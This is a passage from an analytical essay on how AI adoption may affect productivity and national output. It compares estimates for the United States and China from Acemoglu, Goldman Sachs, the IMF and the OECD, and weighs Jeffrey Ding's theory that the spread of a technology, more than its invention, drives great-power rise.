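Early adopters then grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Economists call this pattern, in which productivity dips before it climbs, a J-curve.

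The later gains apply only to businesses that survived, so they overstate what a plant can expect when it first installs AI. The data also end in 2022 and don't record the year each plant adopted, so they can't show how long the dip lasts. Looking only at the plant that installs AI may miss part of the benefit. Plants that didn't use AI but belonged to a firm that did had about 40% higher output per worker, though that estimate also comes from instrumental variables and needs the same caution.

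If the pattern holds elsewhere, a country whose factories adopt industrial AI quickly could have worse productivity figures for a few years than one whose factories wait.

### The case for China's factories

The most detailed argument that China's factories will give it an advantage is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), by an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The paper describes two cycles that reinforce each other.

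The digital cycle starts with low prices. Most Chinese labs let anyone download their models and charge little for using them. In January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), a quarter of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. Low prices attract users, and wide use helps the labs improve their models.

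In the physical cycle, cheap models let more factories, warehouses and robots use AI. Their use produces data about real production, which helps to build better models. China's government encourages this by treating data as a factor of production, like land or labor, and by letting companies record it as an asset on their balance sheets. American export controls mainly restrict the advanced chips used to train the largest models. Luong argues that the controls do little to stop the physical cycle, because running a model in a factory takes much less computing power than training one.

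China does have the scale for this. According to the International Federation of Robotics, 64% of the industrial robots in the world's electronics industry are in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country's electronics makers installed another 96,400 in 2025, and that carmakers and the metal and machinery industry each installed almost 79,000. The phone maker that needs 1,000 photos of scratches will get them soonest where factories make the most phones. Earlier research cited by McElheran and colleagues also found that predictive software pays off in plants that make a few products in large quantities, as many Chinese electronics factories do.

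The physical cycle is weakest where data must get from the factory to the lab. A factory that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers sends no data back to the lab that made the model. Its managers may also prefer to keep production data from competitors. Even if they shared everything, photos of scratched casings would be little use to a steelworks, for the same reason that each site needs its own model. A large group with 20 similar plants could pass data between them, and makers of general-purpose robots might benefit from data on many kinds of movement. For most factory data, though, it's hard to see how the advantage would reach the whole country. Luong is also cautious, saying only that such data may compound into an advantage.

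Thin profit margins are another problem, because the excess capacity that makes Chinese hardware cheap also leaves many of its makers with little profit. If AI at first lowered productivity by 1.33%, as in the American plants, a factory with annual sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 4 million would lose output worth about 1.3 million yuan, or a third of its profit. A competitor earning 12 million on the same sales would lose only a ninth. Thin margins also make savings attractive, since cutting the first factory's costs by 1% would raise its profit by nearly a quarter, but it has to get through the dip first. And if all its competitors install the same system, prices will probably fall and much of the benefit will go to customers, many of them abroad.

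Small suppliers have a harder time justifying the cost of an inspection system. A workshop with 60 workers might have four inspectors. If each costs $15,000, a system that did 70% of their work would save $42,000 a year. At a hypothetical price of $100,000, it would take well over two years to pay for itself, before any running costs. A workshop that makes small batches to order may also switch to a different part before it has enough photos of the last one. If its records are on paper, someone has to digitize them first. Makers of similar parts could share the cost of a system, and other moldmakers already use the one developed in Qingdao. Sharing a system works best for suppliers whose products are nearly the same.

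Finally, there is little proof that gains in Chinese factories come from AI rather than from ordinary automation. If output per worker rises in China's electronics industry, the simplest explanation is the robots it has been buying, most of which probably repeat programmed movements. The savings at the Qingdao mold factory are also hard to attribute to AI, because its staff first had to clean up its drawings, which saves time and prevents mistakes even without AI. Measuring how much of the savings comes from AI would require a comparison with a similar mold factory that cleaned up its drawings but did not adopt AI.

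## From adoption to national output

One mold factory's savings make no visible difference to a country's output, but similar savings in many thousands of firms would. Economists add up these savings with a short formula that has separate terms for job mix and adoption, so they can calculate how much faster a country with less desk work has to adopt AI to make up for it.

### The standard calculation

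A bakery that spends 2% of its costs on bookkeeping, and halves that cost with AI, can make the same bread for 1% less. Bookkeeping became 50% cheaper, but it was only a small part of the business. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the same reasoning works for a whole economy, as long as the changes are small and markets work reasonably well. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem to AI:

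productivity gain = cost share of the tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where firms use it × average saving

For the United States over ten years, Acemoglu's numbers are:

1. The tasks AI can affect make up 19.9% of the cost of all tasks.
2. Firms find AI profitable in 23% of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, not chatbots.
3. AI cuts the labor cost of a task by 27%. Labor is 57% of the total cost, so the overall saving is 15.4%.

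Multiplying 0.199 by 0.23 and 0.154 gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use larger numbers in the same formula. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aghion and Bunel assume AI can affect 60% of tasks, firms will use it in half of those, and it saves 40% of labor costs. With the same 57% labor share, the gain is 6.8%, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. Their share of affected tasks is about three times as large as his, their adoption rate about twice, and their cost saving about one and a half times.

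Acemoglu expects modest savings because the available studies mostly cover tasks that are easy for AI, and later tasks will depend more on context and judgment. That is a fair point about any fixed set of AI models, but the models keep improving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran Acemoglu's formula using experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It assumes that the time a task takes falls by 8% a year as models improve, to 43% of the original time after ten years, and it finds a much larger gain than Acemoglu does. The 27% saving also comes from experiments with AI tools that are now several generations old, so 0.7% is probably too low.

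### Two economies that differ only in their jobs

Deskland and Millland are two invented countries that are identical except for their jobs. Desk work accounts for 60% of costs in Deskland and 30% in Millland. In both countries, AI can affect half of all desk work and a tenth of everything else, and it cuts costs by 15% wherever firms use it.

AI can therefore affect 34% of Deskland's costs (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 22% of Millland's (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1). If firms in both countries use AI in 30% of the tasks it can affect, Deskland gains 0.34 × 0.30 × 0.15, or 1.5%, and Millland gains 1.0%.

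Millland can make up the difference by using AI at about 1.55 times Deskland's rate (0.34 ÷ 0.22). If Deskland uses AI in 30% of the possible tasks, Millland has to use it in 46%.

This works only for a while, because no country can use AI in more than 100% of the tasks AI can affect. Once Deskland passes 65%, Millland can't catch up even at 100%. In the table, Deskland's use rises by 5 percentage points a year and Millland's by 8.

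| Year | Deskland: use | Deskland: gain | Millland: use | Millland: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.28% | 40% | 1.32% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.55% | 80% | 2.64% |
| 15 | 75% | 3.83% | 100% | 3.30% |
| 20 | 100% | 5.10% | 100% | 3.30% |

Millland is slightly ahead for almost 13 years and then falls permanently behind, so a forecast that stops at year ten would miss the reversal. In this calculation, faster adoption gives a country an early lead, but the long-run leader depends on job mix, unless AI gets better at factory work and raises the 10% figure.

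China's estimated exposure score of 0.25 to 0.27 is closer to the American score of 0.323 than Millland's exposed share is to Deskland's. If these scores were cost shares, China would tie with the United States by using AI 1.2 to 1.3 times as widely in the work AI can affect. The scores are not quite cost shares, because they count workers rather than wages. Counting wages lowers the multiple India needs to tie with the United States from about 1.5 to 1.4, and it would probably lower China's too.

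### Goldman Sachs on China and the United States

The most quoted comparison of AI's economic effects in the United States and China comes from Goldman Sachs. In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the bank expected generative AI to raise gross domestic product (GDP) over ten years by about 8% in China and 15% in the United States.

The bank's economists attribute the gap to the different mix of jobs in each country. Farming, manufacturing and construction account for about half of Chinese jobs and 19% of American ones. Finance and professional services, which AI can affect most, account for less than 3% of jobs in China and 14% in the United States.

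Goldman had previously expected China to gain 9%, but lowered the figure to 8% after adding more detailed data on employment by industry. It also brought the gains forward, forecasting more than 30% adoption in China by 2030, up from 10–20%, and full adoption within 15 years. It expected AI to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to China's GDP by 2030, up from 0.1. China in Goldman's forecast is therefore much like Millland.

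The bank's more recent comments on AI and growth concern spending on AI rather than its effect on productivity, so they don't revise the 8% or the 15%. *高盛：AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速* (TechNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank's chief China economist, Hui Shan, said AI-related industries were helping China's economy but their contribution might shrink. In November the bank estimated that AI spending adds only about 0.1 percentage points to American growth, according to *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026). American companies spend roughly $600 billion a year on AI, but much of it buys imported chips and servers, which add to other countries' output.

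Goldman estimates a wider gap between the gains China and the United States would get from AI than exposure scores suggest. If the two countries used AI equally, a Chinese exposure score of 0.25 to 0.27 would imply a gain 77% to 84% as large as the American one, but Goldman's figure is 53%. Part of the difference may come from sorting workers by industry, which does not count office staff in Chinese factories separately. The two methods also use different definitions of the work AI can do. Goldman's estimate is more reliable on the direction of the gap than on its size.

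### The IMF's estimates for the world

Cerutti and colleagues, who work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), ran a similar comparison for the whole world. They start from an assumed productivity gain in one country and rescale it for the others:

gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark country's exposure × preparedness)

Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations with above-median AI exposure. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and it replaces adoption in Acemoglu's formula. The researchers then feed the gains into a model of the world economy, which adds the effects of investment and trade.

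If AI brings large productivity gains, GDP after ten years is 5.4% higher in the US, 4.4% higher in the EU and Switzerland, and 3.5% higher in China. If the productivity gains are small, the increases are 1.8%, 1.5% and 1.2%.

The formula makes it possible to separate jobs from preparedness. Cerutti and colleagues give exposure for three broad sectors in each country. Weighting these by the sectors' shares of GDP gives an overall exposure of about 0.41 for China and 0.66 for the United States. Preparedness is 0.64 for China and 0.77 for the United States. By this rough calculation:

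- China as it is would get 52% of the American productivity gain.
- With American preparedness, it would get 62%.
- With American exposure, it would get 83%.

Jobs therefore matter much more than preparedness in the IMF's comparison. China's GDP gain is a larger share of America's in the full model, about 65%, probably because that model also includes investment and trade.

Little of the exposure gap between China and the United States comes from their different mix of sectors. If China had the American mix of the three broad sectors, its exposure would rise only from 0.41 to 0.43. The rest comes from different jobs within each sector. In the sector the IMF calls AI-intensive, which includes finance, telecommunications, computers and pharmaceuticals, 58% of Chinese workers have highly exposed jobs, compared with 85% of Americans. The sectors are so broad that farming and manufacturing share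 one, which hides some differences in industry. Even so, the result suggests that a country's mix of industries is a poor guide to what it gains from AI.

The researchers say they took employment data from the ILO, which has no detailed occupational counts for China, so China's exposure figures are probably rougher than the others. They also measure exposure by workers alone, which they point out may understate how much robots and other machines in Chinese factories could gain from AI. If so, the 3.5% is too low, and the error would be larger for China than for countries with less manufacturing.

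### The OECD's estimates for rich countries

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues applied Acemoglu's method to each sector of the G7 economies in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They assume that AI saves 30% on the tasks where firms use it. AI can affect 50% to 80% of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

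The five sectors most exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23% of the British one, but only around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. The team projects that 30% to about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany will use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. The ranges cover a slow path modeled on the spread of electricity, a medium one modeled on computers and the internet, and a fast one modeled on mobile phones.

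AI then adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. For comparison, computers and communications technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the boom that began in the mid-1990s.

The rounded figures allow only a rough split between sector mix and adoption:

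- **Slow path:** Adoption in Italy and Japan is about half the American rate (15% against 30%), and so is the gain (0.2 points against 0.4). Assumed adoption can account for the whole gap.
- **Fast path:** Adoption is only about a sixth lower (50% against 60%), but the gain is almost 40% lower (0.8 points against 1.3). Most of the gap must come from what their economies produce.

As in Deskland and Millland, job mix matters more as adoption nears its ceiling. The split probably understates the role of job mix on the slow path. The team had no comparable adoption data for Japan or the United Kingdom, so it estimated their rates partly from their mix of sectors, along with skills and digital infrastructure. A large manufacturing sector can therefore lower Japan's estimated gain through both exposure and adoption.

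Even for a single economy, estimates depend heavily on the assumptions used. Cerutti and colleagues cite an IMF exercise that applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe's economic structure. The estimated gain over five years is about 0.8% with Acemoglu's adoption rates and savings, and about 1.1% with country-specific adoption rates and a different measure of exposure.

The table converts the OECD team's yearly figures into ten-year totals. The OECD figures measure labor productivity, while the others measure GDP, so the last column is a better guide than the totals.

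| Estimate | United States | Comparison | Comparison as a share of the US gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 15% | China, 8% | 53% |
| Cerutti and colleagues, large gains | 5.4% | China, 3.5% | 65% |
| Cerutti and colleagues, small gains | 1.8% | China, 1.2% | 67% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, fast path | 14% | Italy and Japan, 8% | 60% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, slow path | 4% | Italy and Japan, 2% | 50% |

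Economists disagree by a factor of eight about how much the United States will gain, but much less about how other countries compare with it. In every row, the comparison country gets between half and two-thirds of the American gain. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from five independent estimates, because all five multiply some measure of exposure by some measure of adoption.

### What workers say they save

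These are all projections, but the first measurements of AI's effect are now available. Bick and colleagues asked workers who had used generative AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The researchers counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five, which keeps the estimate low.

American workers saved 2.3% of their working hours on average, counting non-users as saving nothing. Savings in the six European countries ranged from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the United Kingdom and averaged 1.4%. Most of the difference comes from how many people use AI. Users saved 6.1% of their hours in the United States and 4.8% in the lowest European country, a much smaller relative gap than among all workers.

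People aren't very good at guessing how long work would have taken under other conditions, so the researchers compared the survey answers with experiments. Across all seven countries, users reported saving 0.6 hours for each hour they spent with AI. In eight studies, productivity gains averaged 31%, ranging from 5% for taxi drivers with AI route suggestions to 96% for radiologists with an AI diagnosis tool. The researchers consider the survey answers broadly in line with these results.

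The average effect of AI can also include losses for some users. Bick and colleagues cite a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Revenue rose by 15% for those already doing well and fell by 10% for those doing badly, apparently because the two groups acted on different suggestions. The average saving in Acemoglu's formula may therefore be lower in a country where many small businesses are struggling.

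If workers put all of the 2.3% of hours they already save into equally useful work, and labor's share of costs were 57%, productivity would rise by about 1.3%, nearly twice what Acemoglu forecast for a decade. Either his forecast is too low, or much of the saved time isn't turning into output.

### What national statistics show

The same team compared growth in output per worker with the share of firms using AI in 2025 across industries in 29 European countries, after removing the average growth of each country and each industry. Industries with 10 percentage points more adoption had 2 to 5 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth, both from 2019 to 2024 and from 2022 to 2024.

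For the United States, the researchers measured adoption by the share of workers using AI and compared each industry's productivity growth with its own pre-pandemic trend. Ten percentage points more adoption was associated with 3.7 points of extra growth between late 2019 and late 2025, or 2.9 points counting only from late 2022. Applied to the 11-point gap in adoption between American and European workers, this would mean that AI raised productivity 3 to 4 points more in the United States than in Europe.

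Bick and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the extra growth. If ten more workers in every hundred use AI, and each saves 6.1% of their hours, the industry saves about 0.6% of its hours, but the extra American growth is five to six times that. AI might help in ways that workers don't count as saved time, such as better products, but it is more likely that some industries were growing quickly for other reasons and also took up AI early. Software companies, for example, did well when people moved their work and shopping online in the pandemic.

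The researchers found that AI adoption in 2025 didn't predict productivity growth from 2015 to 2019, so the industries that use AI now weren't already pulling ahead before the pandemic. This rules out a long-standing difference between industries, but not one that began in 2020. The European result for the period from 2019 also loses statistical significance without utilities, whose productivity swings a lot.

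If AI were already transforming the economy, the effect should also appear in national productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. It is also almost exactly the average for 1995 to 2025, when American output per hour rose by 85%, or about 2.1% a year.

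A 2.3% saving in hours, built up over about three years after ChatGPT's release, would add about 0.7 points a year to growth if none of the saved time were wasted. That could have raised growth above its long-run average for a while, but normal fluctuations could hide an effect that small. Early productivity losses at the factories that invest in AI would hide a little more of it.

### Where the saved time goes

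An accountant who saves two hours a week might use them to take on another client, check the accounts more carefully or leave early. Only the new client clearly adds to GDP. More careful accounts have some value, but little of it will show up in the statistics.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) summarizes research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found in Danish records that chatbot adoption had little effect on workers' earnings or hours. Employers may have kept the benefit of the time saved, in which case output could still have risen. Or the benefit may have been small, or gone into work nobody pays for. Earnings records can't show which of these happened.

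Statistical offices value many government services at what they cost to provide, because these services have no market price. If a county office uses AI to write its reports twice as fast with the same staff, measured output stays the same. A country with many civil servants could therefore gain more from AI than its GDP shows, provided the work they speed up is useful.

Job losses can also reduce consumer spending. Goldman Sachs warns that this could happen in China and further weaken an economy with a severe property slump and falling prices, even as productivity rises in the firms that use AI. The bank's economists expect displaced workers to take several years to find jobs in other sectors.

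### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Software shows how a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

A gap like that can arise when only part of the work speeds up. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the other 64% is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, coding shrinks from 36 units of work to 13. The whole job then takes 77 units instead of 100, so the team can release 30% more. The 36% is invented to match the finding, and the real explanation could be different. For example, some of the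 extra code may not be worth releasing.

Even if coding took no time at all, this team could release only 56% more, because the other 64 units would remain. Each doubling of coding speed also adds less than the one before. The first raises releases by 22%, but after the full 180% rise, coding is only 17% of the work and another doubling adds 9%. Hulten's theorem uses a task's cost share before AI arrives, so it overstates the gain when bottlenecks like these limit the effect of a large saving.

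Economists call the slow steps "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Jones, who argues that they can prevent the burst of growth one might expect when AI automates production and research. The same paper describes a model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through enough tasks fast enough. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will also take over the slow steps. AI agents can already write, review and test code, so today's 64% may change.

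Weak links affect countries differently depending on how much desk work they do. A carmaker that designs a new model in half the time still needs months to build and test prototypes, so AI in its offices speeds up sales only a little. An advertising agency has fewer physical steps to slow it down. Using AI for the same desk work may therefore yield less in a manufacturing firm than in a service firm, a difference the standard formula doesn't include.

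### Slow sectors that grow

When something gets much cheaper, people often don't buy proportionally more of it. In farming, the classic case, output per worker in rich countries has grown by more than 4% a year, more than twice as fast as in services, yet farms now employ less than 3% of workers in most of those countries. As food got cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, including haircuts and hospital care, where productivity grows slowly. As those sectors take up more of the economy, overall growth slows. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s.

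*Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Yan Liu (2024), applies the idea to AI. Its model has four sectors: farming, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services cover information technology, finance and professional services. Education and healthcare count as low-skill, despite employing many graduates, because they use less digital technology and trade little across borders.

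Liu first assumes that AI makes productivity growth in high-skill services 50% faster and has no effect on other sectors. This raises real income growth by only 0.046 percentage points a year at first, and the effect fades as work shifts to sectors with slower productivity growth. After 100 years, incomes are 2.4% higher than they would be without AI. If AI speeds up productivity growth in all four sectors, with high-skill services gaining most, incomes are 19% higher. If it also leads to new products that change what people want to buy, they are 28% higher.

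These numbers look small beside Goldman's 15% in ten years, and they are probably too low. The model has no capital, so companies can't invest more as they become more productive. It also leaves out what firms buy from one another, although much accounting, software and legal advice is sold to other businesses. Liu acknowledges that this omission may understate demand for high-skill services. The comparison between 2.4% and 19% is more useful than either figure alone, because both come from the same model.

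AI can also change prices in one country relative to another. In the IMF's model, the United States gains most in services that it doesn't trade, such as education and healthcare. Those services become cheaper relative to the same services abroad, and the dollar loses some of its real value. Comparing the American and Chinese economies in dollars would then understate the American gain, even though Americans were getting more for their money.

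Liu's result casts doubt on the idea that a country with many bankers, lawyers and programmers will pull far ahead. These jobs gain most from AI at first, but if the gains don't spread, the sectors that rely on them make up a shrinking share of the economy. In the United States, AI could also speed up work in schools, hospitals and shops, which employ far more people than banks do. In Liu's model, the large gains come only when AI reaches these sectors.

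## Whether the gains change the balance between major powers

AI in American schools, hospitals and shops would make Americans richer, but it would give the United States an advantage over China only if China gained less from it. Strategic advantage also has to last, so a gain that a rival matches two years later matters little.

China's GDP is about 65% of America's, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of his book with a reply. In 2021 the figure was about three-quarters. It fell even though China's economy grew faster than America's, because Chinese prices fell, American prices rose and the yuan weakened. It is hard to name anything that this ten-point swing stopped either country from doing. A gain from AI should therefore count as a shift in the balance of power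 only if it is larger than that or lasts much longer, and if it lets one state do something new, such as outbuild its rival's navy without cutting pensions.

### Why Ding thinks spreading a technology beats inventing it

Many scholars attribute the rise of great powers to leading sectors. On this view, a country invents the main products of a new industry, keeps its rivals out for a few decades and uses the profits to pull ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors."

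Ding disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, which no country can keep to itself. The argument has four steps:

1. A general-purpose technology such as electricity appears, and firms in several countries are soon close to the frontier.
2. It does little for productivity until each industry adapts to it, as factory owners did when they rearranged their machines around electric motors.
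3. Adapting it takes a great many fairly ordinary engineers, so the country that trains the most people to a decent standard gets there sooner.
4. Productivity then grows faster across its whole economy for decades, and that growth pays for military and diplomatic influence.

Engineers matter because they turn a few experts' tricks into standard methods that other people can follow, as Ding explains in a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Inventing things first matters less because most useful knowledge comes from abroad. Ding's testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated in other countries.

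### The United States, Britain and Germany, 1870–1914

In 1870 Britain was the leading industrial economy, and Germany and the United States were catching up. Germany had the most impressive new industry. Its companies came to dominate the world market for synthetic dyes, even though a British chemist had made the first successful one, and Americans sent their best chemistry students to Germany for doctorates. If leading sectors decided which country rose, Germany would have been a strong candidate.

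The American strength was in machine tools, the powered lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal to shape. Under the older method, a skilled worker filed each part of a gun until it fitted the parts around it, so a part from one gun wouldn't fit another. Accurate machine tools made parts so alike that workers could assemble them quickly and replace them from stock. The new method began in gun-making, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and, later, cars used much the same tools.

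Americans used these tools in almost every branch of industry. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding calls interchangeable parts a key reason the United States grew faster than Britain or Germany. Ding attributes this to a wider base of mechanical engineers. Even in chemistry, the United States gained by applying basic processes across many industries, while German scientists made the famous discoveries.

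The United States also had a huge home market, plenty of land and minerals, and millions of immigrants, which might have made it the largest economy even with mediocre engineers. Ding accepts that technology isn't the whole story, and told a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book doesn't try to explain everything about Britain's earlier rise. The case is stronger evidence against the leading-sector account than for Ding's own, because Germany led a major new industry and still didn't overtake the United States, but a comparison of three countries can't show that engineers made the difference.

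Japan is a similar case. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and semiconductor components, but computers spread more slowly through its service industries than through American ones. Ding blames restrictive immigration rules and a centralized approach to teaching software engineering. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States and too comfortable to reform. Its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019.

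### Is China better at inventing than at spreading?

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". To measure it, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. For example, research spending by a country's top three companies counted as innovation, and links between universities and businesses counted as diffusion.

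The table gives the average ranks, along with other evidence from the Senate testimony. Lower ranks are better.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology, 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
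| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

The first two rows partly reflect size. A big country has an advantage when an index looks only at its three best universities or companies, but not when an indicator covers the whole country, including poor provinces. The United States also drops 15 places between innovation and diffusion, but China drops 33, so China probably still has a real deficit in diffusion after allowing for size, though a smaller one than the ranks suggest.

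All of these figures also predate ChatGPT. They describe how well China spread earlier technologies, which is relevant because countries that were quick to adopt one technology are usually quick to adopt the next. But Chinese companies have made a lot of progress since then. In 2023 Ding and two co-authors thought that China was years behind in language models, and by January 2026 a cheap Chinese model had matched one of OpenAI's on a combined index of benchmarks.

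An obvious objection is that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly. Ding agrees that it did, but considers these technologies exceptions. Electric cars are a different kind of exception because they have essentially one use, transport. AI can change how people design, build and drive cars, while better electric cars do little for AI.

Robot adoption is now weaker evidence against Ding's argument than many people assume. Ding listed robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. The corrected figures for robots per factory worker put China well behind the United States, which supports his claim.

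Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher, makes a better case for China in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. Chen argues that the arrangements behind China's electric cars could also spread AI. Beijing sets a direction, local governments follow it, state investors provide capital, large manufacturers become the first customers, and a huge home market lets companies grow quickly. Chen and the Harvard professor Meg Rithmire see this already happening with humanoid robots, whose makers have won contracts with companies such as BYD and the battery maker CATL.

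That could work very well for robots, which a company can make in large numbers and sell to many factories. It seems less suited to thousands of small firms with different needs, which is Ding's usual objection to central planning. Ding cites the Soviet Union, which could meet production targets for new technology but couldn't get smaller firms to want it. The comparison is limited, since Chinese private companies compete fiercely and Soviet ones hardly existed.

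Di Guo and Chenggang Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that China's problem is demand. They say high American wages make companies want automation, while China has falling prices, high unemployment and too much capacity. This fits the calculation for inspection systems, which take far longer to pay for themselves where wages are low. Guo and Xu also say that industrial revolutions have happened only under democratic capitalism. This argument is weak because there have been only a few industrial revolutions, and the German Empire industrialized very fast without being much of a democracy.

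Around 2020, China was probably better at inventing digital technology than at spreading it, but it is unclear whether that is still true of AI. The most useful evidence would be a regular survey of how small Chinese firms use AI, but no reliable one exists.

### What job mix adds to the theory

Ding's theory explains which countries gain mainly by their skills and institutions, and job mix has no particular role in it. The American case looks like a counterexample to the idea that job mix decides who gains. In 1870 about half of American workers were in farming, compared with less than a quarter in Britain. Based on how many people worked in factories, where the new machines were most useful, one would have expected Britain to gain more. By 1910 the American farm share had fallen to about a third, partly because the machines changed what people did for a living.

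A country's job mix mostly determines how much it could gain from AI, while skills and Ding's other factors mostly determine how quickly it gets those gains. Jobs in Japan and the United States are almost equally exposed to AI, but the two countries use it at very different rates, so skills, management and institutions must affect the speed of adoption. They don't determine how much work there is for AI to do. Even with perfect engineers, China's current job mix would leave it with less desk work per person than the United States.

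A country's supply of engineers and its supply of white-collar workers overlap, because engineers are white-collar workers. Both favor the United States, so an American lead over China wouldn't show which one was responsible.

AI could make Ding's factors less important, since a company that can ask a chatbot to connect its invoicing software may not need an engineer. Ding concedes that adopting AI may require communication skills as much as engineering skills. If so, the advantage the United States gets from training engineers would shrink, and its advantage in desk jobs would matter relatively more.

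Institutions can also change faster than a country's job mix. A government can turn away students in a month, but moving a quarter of its workers into offices takes decades. In a South China Morning Post interview, partly reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says the Trump administration has done much more harm than good to America's ability to spread AI. He has also warned against shutting out Chinese students, who add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

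### How much the gains would move relative output

Goldman Sachs expects generative AI to raise output over ten years by 15% in the United States and 8% in China. Those numbers give the relative change:

- 1.15 ÷ 1.08 = 1.065, so American output rises by about 6.5% relative to Chinese output.
- Spread over ten years, that is about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.
- If nothing else changed, China's GDP would fall from 65% of America's to 61%.

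By comparison, China's official growth rate has been close to 5% in recent years and America's has been between 2 and 3%. AI would therefore offset between a fifth and a third of the current gap in growth rates, so China would keep catching up, but more slowly.

The result depends mostly on how fast China grows without AI. The table assumes that the American economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and that prices and exchange rates stay the same. The last column uses the IMF researchers' estimated gains of 5.4% for the United States and 3.5% for China instead of Goldman's.

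| Chinese growth without AI | China's share of US GDP after ten years, no AI | With Goldman's gains | With the IMF's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 61% | 64% |
| 3% | 72% | 67% | 70% |
| 4.5% | 83% | 78% | 81% |

AI lowers China's share by at most five points in any row, which is half the swing since 2021. The difference between rows is much larger. If China's growth slows to 3%, AI would cancel about two-thirds of its remaining progress on Goldman's numbers, which would matter a lot to anyone expecting China to overtake the United States. But the slowdown would account for most of the change from the bottom row. Growth forecasts may also already include some of AI's effect, in which case adding it again would count it twice.

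Goldman expects China to adopt quickly, but as with Millland, adopting early would bring extra output for a few years and no lasting lead. Suppose China gets its whole 8% gain in five years, while the American gain builds up evenly over ten. After five years the United States has gained 7.5%, so China is ahead by about half a percent. The United States passes China a few months later, and by year ten its lead is the same 6.5% as before.

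Slow AI adoption in the United States would help China much more than fast adoption in China would. If American firms got only 53% of their potential gain, both countries would gain 8%. Ding's argument is a warning that a country with the better job mix can waste its advantage in this way.

The job mix also matters more if AI is far more powerful than these forecasts assume. If AI doubled American output and China's percentage gain were the same 53% of America's, Chinese output would rise by 53% and China's GDP would fall from 65% of America's to 50%. Whether job mix can change the balance of power therefore depends on how large the gains are, and forecasts of the gains differ by a factor of eight even for the next ten years.

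### From output to power

A country has to feed, house, police and care for its own people before it can spend anything abroad, so total GDP is an imperfect measure of its power. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore multiplies total GDP by GDP per person. Ding uses this kind of measure to argue that China has further to go than Japan did at its peak.

Whether the gains change the balance between major powers depends on how you compare prices. The table scores each country relative to America, which is set at 1. It uses round population figures, with Japan at half of America's population in the 1990s and China at four times America's today. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is already about 1.3 times the size of America's.

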